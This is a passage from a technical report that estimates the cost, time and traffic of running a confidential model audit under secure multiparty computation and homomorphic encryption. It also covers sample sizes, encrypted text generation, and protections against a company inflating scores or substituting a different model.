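### How much of the key material is fixed

The best straight line through the three key sizes that Ma and colleagues report for FuseFSS with LLaMA-7B is

47 + 1.36n gigabytes for n tokens,

and it misses none of the three by more than 0.4 GB. As with Sigma, the fixed part is close to the 48 GB that one party's shares of the weight masks would take up at eight bytes per weight.

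Llama2-13B provides a separate check. Its blocks hold 1.96 times as many weights as Llama2-7B's, but a pass computes only about 1.57 times as many intermediate numbers. Gupta and colleagues report keys 1.64 times as large. Subtracting eight bytes per weight from both models' keys leaves 207 GB for Llama2-7B and 324 GB for Llama2-13B, a ratio of 1.57, which matches the ratio of intermediate numbers. Subtracting much more or much less per weight would not produce this match.

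The figures for LLaMA-3.1-8B fit less well and are weak evidence either way. Their fixed part is about 57 GB, while one 64-bit number per weight would come to 52 GB. The figures also lie on a straight line to the last printed digit, although the keys for attention should grow faster than in proportion to prompt length.

The way masked multiplication works explains where a fixed part could come from. Suppose x = 7 has the mask r = 30 and w = 5 has the mask s = 60, so that both parties see 37 and 65. The product is

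xw = 37 × 65 − 37s − 65r + rs = 2,405 − 2,220 − 1,950 + 1,800 = 35.

The parties know 37 and 65, and they need shares of s, r and rs. Gupta and colleagues count the same three numbers in the key for one multiplication, except that their last number also includes the mask for the output. With matrices, each number becomes a table. For a 128-token input and a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the tables for r and rs have 524,288 entries each, while the table for s has 16.8 million. The table for s stays the same size however short the prompt is.

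The fixed 48 GB is therefore almost certainly each party's shares of the weight masks. This is an inference from the sizes and the protocol; neither paper gives this breakdown.

### One set of masks for the weights

Weights are an exception to the rule against reusing masks, because each weight has the same value in every item. If the company keeps the mask 60 for w = 5, the auditor sees 65 in both the first item and the next, and learns nothing new. The numbers computed from the question change, so they need new masks for each item. The term rs changes with r, so the dealer has to send new shares of it for every item.

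The exception holds only while the weights stay the same. If the company updated its model halfway through and kept the old masks, the auditor could subtract one set of masked weights from the other and learn the whole update. Each new version of the model therefore needs new masks.

Sending the weight masks once for all 5,153 items, instead of once per item, saves each party 5,152 deliveries of 48.25 GB, or 249 TB. The company also sends its masked weights, about 39 GB, once instead of 5,153 times.

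| | Sigma, 128 tokens, new weight masks per item | Sigma, one set | FuseFSS, 75 tokens, new weight masks per item | FuseFSS, one set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key material for each party | 1,316 TB | 1,068 TB | 772 TB | 523 TB |
| Price of sending it to both | $52,600 | $42,700 | $30,900 | $20,900 |
| Masked weights sent by the company | 200 TB | 0.04 TB | 200 TB | 0.04 TB |
| Time, with preparation | 15.5 days | 13.1 days | 8.5 days | 6.1 days |

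The times leave out the masked weights, and the FuseFSS columns use the earlier estimate of 150 GB per item. At the same $0.02 per gigabyte, the 200 TB of masked weights would cost another $4,000. Reusing one set of masks would therefore save about $14,000 in either case. The saving is proportionally larger for short questions. The weight masks make up 70% of FuseFSS's keys at 16 tokens, compared with 19% of Sigma's at 128.

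The published figures don't include this saving. Ma and colleagues state that all their preparation material is for one inference only. They reuse only the compiled program for each function from layer to layer, which saves about 9 milliseconds on a 1,150-millisecond BERT-Base run. Gupta and colleagues draw a random mask for every number in the computation, and their key sizes evidently include the weight masks for each input. Achieving the saving would require changing the software.

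The dealer could avoid sending the first 48 GB. The mask for a weight can be any random number, so each party can generate its own shares from a 16-byte seed. The dealer knows both seeds and adds the shares to get the masks. The company also needs the masks to hide its weights, so the dealer would give it both seeds. This works with new masks for every item too, but then the company would have to send 39 GB of masked weights each time.

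### What remains single-use

If the weight masks are reused, each party still needs about 207 GB of preparation data for a 128-token item, and hardly any of it is for the matrix multiplications. The fresh tables for r and rs take up roughly 17 MB per token, compared with a total of 1.36 GB per token in FuseFSS and slightly more in Sigma.

Rounding is probably the largest item. The parties divide by 4,096 after every matrix multiplication. Gupta and colleagues' general method for this division takes 5,063 bits of key, or 633 bytes, for each 48-bit number, according to their formulas. The seven weight multiplications in a block produce 42,496 numbers per token, so the 32 blocks produce 1.36 million. If Sigma uses the general method for all of them, rounding takes 0.86 GB per token, more than half of everything that grows with the prompt. The activation functions, softmax and other steps account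 for the rest.

Items can't share these keys, so the only possible saving is to make them smaller. FuseFSS's compiler does this. On LLaMA-7B with 64 tokens, FuseFSS's total is 8% smaller than Sigma's, and its single-use part, which excludes the weight masks, is 12% smaller.

### Encrypted weights that the auditor keeps

Two parties without a dealer can also take advantage of fixed weights. In BumbleBee, the auditor has to encrypt its share of the numbers and send it to the company at every layer of every item. In *Nimbus* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the company instead encrypts its weights once and sends them to the auditor, who stores them on disk and loads them for each item.

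For each multiplication, the auditor multiplies the encrypted weights by its share of the input, subtracts a table of random numbers and returns the result. The company decrypts this and adds the product of the weights and its own share, which it can compute without encryption. The random table and the company's result are the two shares of the output. The auditor can reuse the encrypted weights any number of times because it never has the key to decrypt them, but it needs a new random table each time because otherwise the company could compare two results.

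The reversal also reduces the computation needed for the multiplication. BumbleBee's polynomials leave gaps in the answer, which the company has to remove before replying. Li and colleagues encrypt each row of the weight matrix as one polynomial. The auditor multiplies whole rows by single numbers and adds them up, so the useful results end up side by side. If a row fills only half a polynomial, the auditor shifts one result along and adds it to another, which fits both in one ciphertext with almost no extra computation. This layout uses far too many ciphertexts to send for every item, but here the company sends them only once.

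Li and colleagues report that weight multiplications ran 2.9 to 12.5 times as fast as in BumbleBee, depending on the network and the matrix. A complete run of BERT-Base, which also benefited from simpler polynomials for the non-linear steps, was at least 2.7 times as fast and needed 60% less traffic.

If the same speed-up held for LLaMA-7B, the weight multiplications for an 8-token prompt would take between 25 and 109 seconds, down from 316 with BumbleBee. The whole pass would take three to four and a half minutes instead of eight. That is close to the 4.6 minutes derived earlier from timings of Vicuna-7B with Nimbus's method for the matrices. The lower estimate of 20 minutes for a 75-token item therefore includes this gain, and subtracting it again would count it twice.

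The transfer is large but manageable, and it happens only once per audit. BumbleBee's ciphertexts take up about 26 bytes per number, so the encrypted weights of a 7-billion-parameter model would need between 170 and 300 GB, depending on how well the rows fill the polynomials. A 1-gigabit link could carry them in 23 to 40 minutes. The auditor would need a fast disk and a powerful machine, though Li and colleagues point out that earlier two-party systems are already designed for a client with about 64 virtual processors and 128 GB of memory.

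A company may still dislike the arrangement because the auditor ends up with a complete encrypted copy of the model, and anyone who later stole the decryption key could open it. Deleting the key after the audit would remove that risk, but the company would then have to encrypt and send everything again for the next audit.

### Combining the products from many items

Hou, Liu and colleagues use fixed weights in another way in *CipherGPT*. A model that writes a long answer multiplies many different tables by the same weight matrix, so *CipherGPT* stacks the tables into one tall table and prepares for all the multiplications together. They designed this for the successive words of one answer, but the items of an audit could be stacked the same way.

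The preparation gives the parties random numbers with a simple relation between them. With the weight w = 5 again, the auditor receives two random numbers, u = 62 and v = 20, and the company receives uw + v = 330, or 30 modulo 100. Once the auditor has its number x = 7, it sends x − u, which is 45 modulo 100. The company computes its share as 45 × 5 + 30 = 255, or 55, and the auditor takes −20, or 80, as its own. The two shares add up to 135, or 35, which is 7 × 5. The only message in the online phase is one masked number for each number in the table.

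A tall table helps because most of the preparation traffic depends on the size of the weight matrix and hardly on the number of rows. In an example from GPT-2, Hou and colleagues combine 256 tables of 256 rows each into one table of 65,536 rows. Per original table, this avoids about 10 MB of ciphertext and 3,065 multiplications under homomorphic encryption, which would have taken more than four seconds. It adds about 1.5 MB of other traffic and a tenth of a second of computing. Overall, they report up to 2.5 times the speed of earlier methods and 11.2 times less traffic.

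An audit of 5,153 items with 75 tokens each has about 386,000 rows, six times as many as the GPT-2 example. But the fixed preparation traffic grows with the number of weights. Under Hou and colleagues' formula, with their settings for GPT-2, preparing all the weights in LLaMA-7B's blocks would take about 56 TB of traffic, or 11 GB per item. BumbleBee would need roughly 4 GB per item for the same multiplications if its compressed ciphertexts were well filled. By this estimate, Hou and colleagues' method would use less traffic than BumbleBee only above about 1.2 million rows, or 16,000 items.

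It also requires a lot of local computing. The formula includes two calls to AES, the standard cipher, per weight per row, and stacking doesn't reduce these. A 75-token item needs about a trillion calls, which would take about an hour at the rate Hou and colleagues assume, about 25 million in a tenth of a second. More processor cores or a graphics processor could shorten this considerably. An audit with much longer questions would supply more rows, but the number of AES calls would grow in proportion.

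### How a short seed becomes a long list

Sending the numbers u and v one by one would take too much communication, so the parties can use a pseudorandom correlation generator instead. They exchange a small amount of data, and each then expands it into a long list whose entries have the required relation to the other party's list.

The method starts with a list of values for u, nearly all zero. Wherever u = 0, the relation uw + v reduces to v, so the two parties only need to hold the same random number. They can get most of these numbers from one seed, which the company expands into two seeds, then four, and so on, forming a tree with a number at the end of every branch. The auditor uses a few oblivious transfers, one per level of the tree, to get enough intermediate seeds to compute every number except the one at a position it has chosen. The company doesn't learn that position. The parties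 do the more demanding work for a product only at the chosen positions, of which Hou and colleagues use 144.

A list with so many zeros would be useless as a mask, so both parties then mix their lists by the same public recipe, in which each new entry is a sum of many old ones. Sums preserve the relation between the lists. If w = 5, the pairs u = 3, v = 40 and u = 8, v = 17 give the company 55 and 57. Adding the pairs gives u = 11 and v = 57, and 11 × 5 + 57 = 112, which is also 55 + 57. After the mixing, the values of u look random to anyone who doesn't know the 144 positions. This security rests on the assumption, called learning parity with noise, that nobody can efficiently find the positions from the mixed list.

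Seed expansion can also produce oblivious transfers in bulk. Older methods send about 128 bits per transfer, while seed expansion sends a small fraction of that. Lu and colleagues already use a protocol of this type, called Ferret, for the comparisons in BumbleBee, so the 6.27 GB they measured for LLaMA-7B already includes this reduction.

### Why seeds don't replace the dealer's keys

Seed expansion works for multiplication triples and oblivious transfers because simple sums preserve the relation between the two lists. In Sigma and FuseFSS, neither party can expand the corrections in a comparison key from its own seed, because each correction depends on both parties' secret seeds and on a mask that neither may know. These corrections take up 3,741 of the 3,996 bits in the key for a softmax comparison.

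Gupta and colleagues use a dealer to make such keys, but mention two ways to make them without one, general secure computation and specialized protocols. With general secure computation, the parties would have to run AES on secret data, and the paper's formula implies 116 AES calls to generate one softmax comparison key. Each call takes about 5,000 multiplications of secret bits. Even if seed expansion supplied all the triples without any traffic, the parties would still have to exchange four bits per multiplication, or roughly 290 KB to create a 500-byte key.

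A 128-token pass of Llama2-7B uses about 8.3 million of these comparisons, so their keys alone would take 2.4 TB of traffic per item. A dealer sends each party about 4 GB for the same purpose. The activation functions and the rounding need many more keys than softmax does.

The best-known specialized protocol, by Doerner and Shelat, avoids running AES on secret data. Each party expands its whole tree locally, including branches the comparison will never use, and the parties jointly compute only the corrections. This is quick for small trees, such as the three-level tree for a lookup in SiLU's 1,024-entry table, so two parties could reasonably make those keys themselves. A softmax comparison key has 29 levels, and a full tree of that depth has 537 million leaves. Each item needs 8.3 million comparisons, so each party would have to generate more than four quadrillion seeds per item.

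The parties could shorten the trees by splitting long numbers into pieces and comparing the pieces separately, but they would need extra rounds to combine the results. BumbleBee already compares numbers in pieces and needs no function keys.

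## How many items are needed, and how long the answers are

Even with batching and shared preparation, each item still takes most of the work it would take on its own. An auditor who needs to reduce the total work substantially has to run fewer items or ask for shorter answers. Fewer items make the score less certain, and shorter answers limit what the audit can test.

### Sampling error

Suppose the auditor draws n items at random from a large pool of possible questions, and the model answers a share p of them correctly. The 95% margin of error is

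1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

In about 95 of 100 such draws, the score falls within this margin of the score the model would get on the whole pool. The table gives the margin for a model that scores 70%, and the time, key material and cost for Sigma to run Llama2-7B on 128-token inputs, including preparation.

| Items | Margin (percentage points) | Time | Key material for each party | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
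| 100 | 9.0 | 7 hours | 26 TB | $1,050 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 36 hours | 128 TB | $5,260 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 3 days | 255 TB | $10,500 |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | 6 days | 511 TB | $21,000 |
| 5,153 | 1.25 | 15.5 days | 1,316 TB | $54,200 |

The cost is proportional to the number of items, but the margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so halving the margin takes four times as many items. Going from 1,000 items to 5,153 costs nearly $44,000 and narrows the margin by about 1.5 percentage points.

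The necessary margin of error depends on the decision. A score of 70% on 100 items is enough if the contract requires at least 60%, but the same score on even 1,000 items may not be enough if it requires 68%. The auditor can start with 100 items and run more only if the score is close to the threshold. Both sides should agree on the stages and the stopping rule beforehand, because an auditor who stops at the first favourable result will pass too many weak models.

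### Choosing a small set well

The auditor can improve on a purely random draw by first running all the items through an open model on its own machine. This needs no encryption and costs a few dollars. Suppose the open model gets 70% of the items right. The secret model will probably do better on those items than on the rest. Say it gets 88% of them right and 28% of the others, for an overall score that is also 70%.

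A random draw of 500 might by chance contain 370 of the easier items, which would raise the score. The auditor can prevent this by drawing exactly 350 items at random from the easier group and 150 from the harder one. The remaining uncertainty comes only from within the groups:

0.7 × 0.88 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.134,

compared with 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for a random draw. The margin falls from 4.0 points to 3.2, which would otherwise take about 780 items. In this example, the rehearsal saves almost $3,000.

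A bolder method is to group items that earlier models tended to get right or wrong together, keep one from each group, and count its answer for the whole group. With 100 groups of about 50 items each, one answer moves the score by a full point. If the new model doesn't follow the old pattern, the score can be far off, and the formula for the margin won't reflect the error because it assumes random draws. This is most likely with a model stronger than any the auditor has tested before, since earlier results are little help in predicting which of the hardest items it will solve. Drawing items at random within each group avoids this problem.

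Small tests are also sensitive to small changes in the arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues tested BERT-Base on 408 items from MRPC, in which the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. It scored 84.31% with ordinary arithmetic and 87.25% with Sigma's, a net difference of 12 items. On 5,463 items from QNLI, the same change moved the score by only 0.03 points. The MRPC result may be unusual, because Ma and colleagues found a difference of one item in a similar test. Still, a three-point change could decide whether a model passes, so the auditor should do a trial run with the exact items it plans to use.

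### When an audit needs many items

Detecting rare failures takes a large sample. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000, an audit of 500 items has a 39% chance of catching at least one. With 5,153 items, the chance is 99.4%. An auditor who finds no failures in n items can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 items with no failures, which would cost roughly $31,500 and take nine days with Sigma.

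The auditor can use fewer items by concentrating on questions that are likely to cause failures. The result then measures performance on those questions, and is weak evidence of how often the model fails in ordinary use.

Comparisons between subgroups need many items too. If the auditor divides 500 items equally among ten languages, each has 50 items and a margin of error of 12.7 points. The margin for the difference between two languages is 18 points, so the audit would miss all but the largest gaps. Narrowing that margin to 5 points takes about 650 items in each language.

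Comparing two versions of a model is easier if both answer the same items, since only the items on which they disagree affect the difference in scores. If two models each score 70% on separate sets of 500 items, the margin of error for the difference is 5.7 points. It falls to 3.6 points if they share one set of 500 and disagree on 17% of it. To calculate this smaller margin, the auditor has to know the number of disagreements, which can't be worked out from the final scores alone. The parties could keep their shares of the match bits from the first audit and count the disagreements under encryption in the second.

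### Answers that take one pass

A multiple-choice item needs one forward pass. The prompt lists the options, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the parties compare the scores for the letters A to D. The options make the prompt longer but add no passes.

A longer answer can also take one pass if only one exact wording counts as correct. Suppose the expected answer is "the old harbour". The auditor appends it to the question, and the parties run the whole text through the model. They then check under encryption whether the model's top prediction is "the" after the question, "old" after "the", and "harbour" after "old". Every prediction matches if and only if the model would have written exactly this answer by always choosing its most likely token. The same check works for LAMBADA words that consist of several tokens.

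It fails when several wordings are acceptable or the model must write out its reasoning before it answers. The model then has to generate the text, with one decoding step for each further token.

### A thousand tokens per answer

If each of the 5,153 answers is 1,000 tokens long, the model must write about 5.15 million tokens. No published system has run an audit of this kind, so the following figures are extrapolations. The straight line fitted to FuseFSS's key sizes for LLaMA-7B gives a fixed 47 GB, almost certainly for the weight masks, plus 1.36 GB per token.

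If the parties reuse one set of weight masks for the whole audit, each party needs

5,153,000 × 1.36 GB ≈ 7 petabytes.

If every decoding step needs new weight masks, these alone take

5,153,000 × 47 GB ≈ 242 petabytes,

for a total of 249. A 9.4-gigabit link would take 69 days to deliver the 7 petabytes to one party and almost seven years to deliver the 249. Reusing the masks saved a modest share of the cost for one-pass items, but for written answers it decides whether a dealer is practical at all.

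Even 7 petabytes is probably too low. The line comes from prompts of 16 to 64 tokens, and in a long answer each new token has to attend to hundreds of earlier ones. A curve through the three key sizes that Ma and colleagues report allows for this growth:

48.3 + 1.28n + 0.00103n² gigabytes for n tokens.

The squared term adds only about 4 GB at 64 tokens, but it nearly doubles the total, to about 13 petabytes, with 1,000-token answers to 75-token questions.

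The dealer also has to prepare for the longest answer the rules allow, since nobody knows in advance when the model will stop.

Distance between the parties adds further delay. A decoding step needs almost as many rounds of communication as a full pass, roughly 1,900 to 2,800 for Llama2-7B. With a delay of 60 milliseconds per round, one answer of 1,000 tokens would require 32 to 47 hours of waiting for messages. The steps within an answer must run in sequence, but the parties can generate many answers in parallel, so a batch of 500 would share the same wait. Batching therefore matters much more for written answers than for one-pass items.

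### Storing earlier attention values

For a 75-token question and a 1,000-token answer, the model's forward passes would process 574,500 token rows in total without a key-value cache and 1,074 with one.

Like the weights, the stored K and V rows don't change, so a protocol like Sigma's can keep the same masks on them in every later step.

Under homomorphic encryption, the saving is smaller than the row counts suggest. Yu and colleagues estimated it for Cachemir, their fully homomorphic system, with one block of Llama-3-8B, a 64-token prompt and a total length of 512 tokens:

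| Version | Time per block for each token |
|---|---|
| Without a cache (MOAI and THOR) | 23,332 s and 32,088 s |
| With a cache | 823 s |
| With fuller ciphertexts as well | 523 s |
| With better-placed bootstraps as well | 478 s |
| The same on a graphics processor | 3.0 s |

The cache alone made a step 28 to 39 times as fast. The gain was limited because a ciphertext in this system holds 32,768 numbers, and a single token's row fills only an eighth of that space. Filling the empty space sped up a step by a further factor of 1.57, and placing the bootstraps better by 1.10. Using a graphics processor then made it another 158 times as fast.

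Thirty-two blocks at 3.0 seconds each give 97 seconds per token. Yu and colleagues got this figure by adding up timings of the separate parts, and calculated the times without a cache from operation counts. The total also includes a share of the time taken to read the 64-token prompt. If they spread that time over the 448 generated tokens, reading the prompt takes about an hour and a half.

*CryptoGen* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) adds a cache to a two-party system that combines homomorphic encryption with secret sharing. New K and V rows go into unused places in existing ciphertexts. When a ciphertext has little capacity left for further computation, the company masks the stored values and sends them to the auditor, who decrypts and re-encrypts them. This refresh takes less than 1% of the running time.

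They tested it on GPT-2 against BOLT, an earlier system without a cache, and report a speed-up of 4.4 to 7.6 times per token. Their timings for a single block show a smaller gain:

| Text length | BOLT | CryptoGen | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 11.9 s | 9.6 s | 1.2× |
| 128 tokens | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 1.7× |
| 256 tokens | 81.1 s | 33.8 s | 2.4× |
| 512 tokens | 225.7 s | 65.6 s | 3.4× |

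At 512 tokens, attention, which compares the new token with the stored rows and combines the results, takes 86% of CryptoGen's time. A cache removes repeated work, but the attention work still grows with the length of the text.

The choice of protocol can matter more than the cache. GPT-2 has 12 blocks, so a CryptoGen step at 128 tokens takes about 197 seconds. BumbleBee runs the same model on an entire 128-token prompt in 184 seconds, although on larger machines.

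### Writing without the auditor

In most of these systems, the auditor decrypts the model's scores after each step, picks the next token and sends it back encrypted. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) presents AR-HE, which runs the whole loop on the company's machine. The machine picks the most likely token under encryption, looks up the row of numbers that represents it and adds the token to the text, without revealing the token to the company. The auditor sends one encrypted prompt and receives the encrypted answer at the end.

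The work is also one of the few to measure encrypted text generation in full. With GPT-2 on one H100 graphics processor, generating a token took 4,715 seconds before the improvements and 544 seconds after all of them. The number of bootstraps fell from 11,751 to 2,535, and the cache alone then reduced it to 1,072. The prompt still took 4,630 seconds, because a cache doesn't help with text the model hasn't processed yet.

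For Llama-3-8B, Kanpak and Unat project 4,260 bootstraps per token, which would take 1,569 seconds before counting any other computation. That is 16 times Cachemir's estimate of 97 seconds for the same model, even though Kanpak and Unat's projection is for a much shorter text. The two systems arrange their data differently. Picking the token under encryption explains little of the gap, since leaving that step to the client saved only 2.2% of the running time on GPT-2. Neither team ran the 8-billion-parameter model from start to finish, so an auditor should treat 97 seconds as optimistic.

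Small errors are also more likely to affect long answers. In a test with a tiny model and prompts of 40 to 52 tokens, AR-HE produced the same tokens as the unencrypted model at every prompt length except 48, where the first token differed. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the approximations can reverse their order. In a one-pass item this changes at most one answer, but in a written answer every later token depends on the one that changed.

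### Guessing several tokens at once

*An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* describes Post, a method in which a small public model proposes tokens and the secret model checks them. Post made text generation 2.1 to 6.0 times as fast across three pairs of models and two networks.

Suppose the public model gave its guessed token a probability of 0.5 and the secret model gives it 0.3. To preserve the secret model's probabilities, the parties should reject the guess with probability 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. Division is slow under encryption, so the auditor instead draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by 0.5, which it can do alone. The parties reject the guess if the product is greater than 0.3, as it is when r = 0.8 and the product is 0.4.

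The parties also do this comparison only for the one score the auditor needs, rather than for all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The auditor fetches a share of that score using oblivious transfer. For eight guesses with Vicuna-7B, this shortened the check from 28.3 seconds to 1.45 seconds, less than the time for one of the model's 32 blocks.

The gain depends on how often the guesses are right. In a database-query task, a public model with 160 million parameters matched Vicuna-7B on 30% of tokens before training on the larger model's output and 59% after. The training needed about a million tokens, which would cost around $10 at commercial prices. A small model from the same family as the secret one had 75% to 84% of its guesses accepted after training. A company that has already released a small version of its model could therefore make the audit cheaper at no extra risk.

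That result also points to a risk for the company. An auditor who receives 5.15 million tokens of written answers has several times as much text as this training used, and could train an imitation of the model on it. Scoring the answers under encryption would prevent this.

Guessing is less useful with a dealer, because each guess uses up single-use keys even if the secret model rejects it. A pass over eight guesses yields about 2.5 to 3.2 tokens. With reused weight masks, guessing would therefore raise the key material per token from 1.36 GB to between 3.4 and 4.4 GB. If every pass needed new weight masks, guessing would instead lower it from 48 GB to about 20 GB.

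### What written answers would cost

The table compares these methods for 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each, at the cloud prices used earlier. All the totals are extrapolations and exclude the time for reading the questions.

| Method | Model | Time per token | Total time on one set of machines | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseFSS, weight masks reused | LLaMA-7B | about 5 s | about 1 month | about $55,000 |
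| FuseFSS, new weight masks at each step | LLaMA-7B | about 42 s | 8 months | about $1 million |
| Post | Vicuna-7B | 85–115 s | 16–22 months | $85,000–$115,000 |
| Cachemir | Llama-3-8B | 97 s | 18 months | about $48,000 |
| AR-HE | Llama-3-8B | at least 1,569 s | at least 25 years | at least $780,000 |

The 5 seconds for FuseFSS is an extrapolation to a single token from its online times for 16 and 32 tokens, and the 42 seconds is the time to deliver the keys. With more machines, the parties could finish any of these audits sooner for about the same money. The cheapest options still cost about nine times as much as 500 one-pass items with Sigma.

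Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so they can use far more than 1,000 tokens on a hard question. Agent tasks also add text from tools, which the model must also read. At 10,000 tokens per answer, the curve for FuseFSS's keys gives about 59 petabytes per party for 500 answers, almost 50 times as much as at 1,000 tokens. Attention to earlier tokens would account for nearly nine tenths of that. The curve is based on much shorter texts, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that an auditor should measure answer lengths on an open model, then set a firm limit before ordering keys.

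## What stronger and weaker guarantees cost

Nearly every cost given so far is for semi-honest security, which can fail if the auditor or the company departs from the protocol. Malicious security costs more, but neither side has to trust the other to follow the protocol. Confidential hardware gives a weaker guarantee because both sides must trust the chip's maker, though a run costs almost the same as one with no protection.

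### When one side cheats

Suppose the parties add up the match bits under encryption, so that each ends up with one share of the total. If the company adds 515 to its share before they combine the two, the score rises by ten percentage points and the auditor can't tell. A party can also send incorrect messages to learn about the other side's data while the results still look normal.

The usual defence attaches a tag to every secret number. Suppose the parties work modulo 101 and the key is 23, which they hold only as shares. The tag of x = 7 is 7 × 23 = 161, or 60 modulo 101, and the parties hold shares of the tag as well. If the company adds 1 to its share of x, the number becomes 8 and its tag should become 8 × 23 = 184, or 83. The company would have to add 23 to its share of the tag, but it doesn't know the key, so it has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing right. Real systems use keys so long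 that a guess is almost certain to fail. This defence adds work because the parties must compute on the tags as well as on the numbers.

*SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) brought this kind of protection to function secret sharing between two parties. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls SHARK the state of the art for that setting and adapts a comparison key half the usual size, which previously worked only for semi-honest parties.

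The clearest measurements for language models come from three-party protocols. *Mosformer*, by Cheng, Xia and colleagues, splits the work among three servers, any one of which may cheat. As in PUMA, each server holds two of the three parts of every secret number, so another server always has a copy of whatever a cheating server tries to change. The servers also check the comparison keys when they make them. The largest models tested were BERT-Base and GPT-2, both with a little over 100 million parameters. The table gives the figures at 1 gigabit per second, with and without the checks against cheating.

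| Model and prompt | Security | Online | Preparation | Total traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 64 tokens | Semi-honest | 9.7 s | 160 s | 20.6 GB |
| GPT-2, 64 tokens | Malicious | 39.3 s | 274 s | 36.7 GB |
| BERT-Base, 128 tokens | Semi-honest | 20.1 s | 323 s | 41.6 GB |
| BERT-Base, 128 tokens | Malicious | 59.5 s | 548 s | 72.0 GB |

The checks make the online phase three to four times as long, but they less than double the total time. With preparation included, Cheng and colleagues' malicious version is slower than BumbleBee, a semi-honest system. On the same machines, it ran GPT-2 in 313 seconds with 36.7 GB of traffic, while BumbleBee, which has no separate preparation, took 124 seconds and 2.8 GB. The speed advantage over semi-honest systems that Cheng and colleagues stress applies only to the online phase.

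Almost all of the preparation time goes into sending data, since 33.7 GB takes 269 seconds at 1 gigabit per second and the measured time was 274 seconds. The traffic can therefore be used to make a rough estimate for a larger model. LLaMA-7B computes about 9.6 times as many activation functions per token as GPT-2. If the preparation traffic grew in the same proportion, a 75-token item would need about 380 GB, somewhat more than the 328 GB of keys that Sigma's dealer sends to its two parties. For 5,153 items, the transfer would take 19 days at 9.4 gigabits per second and cost about $39,000, excluding computation. By this estimate, two sides that can afford a dealer can also afford protection against cheating, provided that they can find a third server that will collude with neither.

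The system gets part of its speed from using shorter numbers for some steps. This cut the running time of a small transformer by 30%, but BERT-Base's score on QNLI fell from 90.6% to 89.1% with the shorter numbers, and only to 90.2% with full-length ones. An auditor would probably choose the full-length numbers and accept the longer running time.

Two parties alone remain the hard case. Cheng and colleagues call malicious two-party inference for transformers an open challenge.

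Until a full solution exists, the auditor can at least make crude cheating risky. It could split the items into 50 batches, get a score for each, and mix in five decoy batches whose expected answers are nonsense, so an honest score on them must be zero. A company that inflated 27 of the 55 batches would have only a 3% chance of missing all five decoys. The decoys add 10% to the bill, but they do nothing to stop either party from stealing data.

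### Proving that the model is the real one

Malicious security forces the company to compute correctly on whatever weights it enters, but doesn't ensure that those are the weights its customers use. A company could train a special model for the audit, run the protocol faithfully and get a correct score for a model that its customers never use.

To rule this out, the company can publish a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that it can't later match to different weights. A hash function such as SHA-256 can produce this fingerprint. The parties then have to check under encryption that the weights used in the audit have the published fingerprint.

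SHA-256 takes about 22,600 multiplications of secret bits for every 64 bytes. Llama2-7B's weights take up about 13.4 GB at two bytes each, so hashing them takes roughly 4.7 trillion multiplications, or 2.4 TB of traffic at four bits per multiplication. Hashing many pieces in parallel and then hashing the results avoids an impossibly long chain of rounds, but could double the traffic to about 5 TB. The traffic would cost $50 to $100 and take up to about an hour on Sigma's link. The parties would also need multiplication triples, and malicious security would increase all of these requirements. However, the parties hash the weights only once per audit, and 5 TB is small compared with the 62 TB that the audit already sends online.

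It is harder to show that the service customers use runs the fingerprinted model. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company can show that an answer came from the committed weights without revealing the weights. The company still sees the question, so these proofs are unsuitable for the secret test items but fine for ordinary customers' questions. The company could later produce proofs for a random sample of its answers.

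A cheaper check is for the auditor to send some harmless questions to the public service and run the same questions in the encrypted audit, at about $10.50 each with Sigma. A different model would soon give different answers, but a lightly modified one might not, and a light modification may be enough to hide a fault.

### Homomorphic encryption alone

With fully homomorphic encryption, the two sides need no dealer and exchange almost no messages. The items stay secret even if the company cheats, because it only holds ciphertext. The score is less safe, because the company could run another model or return a wrong result, and encryption would not reveal it.

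The obstacle has been computing time, and it has shrunk a great deal. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cerium*, ran Llama3-8B on a 128-token prompt and got the first output token in 43 seconds on eight of Nvidia's B200 graphics processors. These are the times on other hardware:

| Graphics processor | One | Eight |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 555 s | 111 s |
| H100 | 370 s | 62 s |
| B200 | 241 s | 43 s |

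Two-party systems without a dealer, such as BumbleBee, probably need 20 to 75 minutes for a shorter prompt, though on ordinary processors.

Much of the improvement comes from memory management. The company has to encode its weights as long polynomials before it can multiply them by a ciphertext, and for this model the encoded weights would fill 112 TB. Jayashankar and colleagues arrange the weights so that each encoded list repeats a short pattern, and the program stores only the pattern. This reduces the total to 982 GB, which fits in the machine's main memory. The program loads each layer's weights onto the graphics processors just before using them. In a separate test on one B200, this planning cut the time from 3,334 seconds to 275. A pass also needs 5,890 bootstraps to refresh the ciphertexts. At 14.5 milliseconds each, they would take about 85 of the 241 seconds on one B200.

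For the whole benchmark, the eight B200s would need

43 s × 5,153 = 221,579 s, or 61.5 hours.

This comes to about $1,800 at the $3.60 an hour used earlier for a machine with one graphics processor. B200s cost more to rent, but even at $10 an hour each, the total would be $4,900, or just under a dollar per item. If the machine's memory could supply all eight processors, running a separate item on each would be cheaper, because eight processors working together on one item are only 5.6 times as fast as one.

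The traffic is small. A table of 128 × 4,096 numbers fills 16 ciphertexts of at most 24 MB each, so the questions for the audit come to about 2 TB, or $40. This assumes that the auditor turns the tokens into rows of numbers itself, which requires the company to hand over its table of token rows, about half a billion of the model's 8 billion weights. Otherwise, the company would have to do the lookup under encryption, at extra cost.

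For questions that take one pass, homomorphic encryption alone now costs less than a tenth as much as Sigma and finishes in under three days instead of 15.5. Encrypting LAMBADA is therefore no longer clearly more expensive than replacing it, at $1.24 for each new passage.

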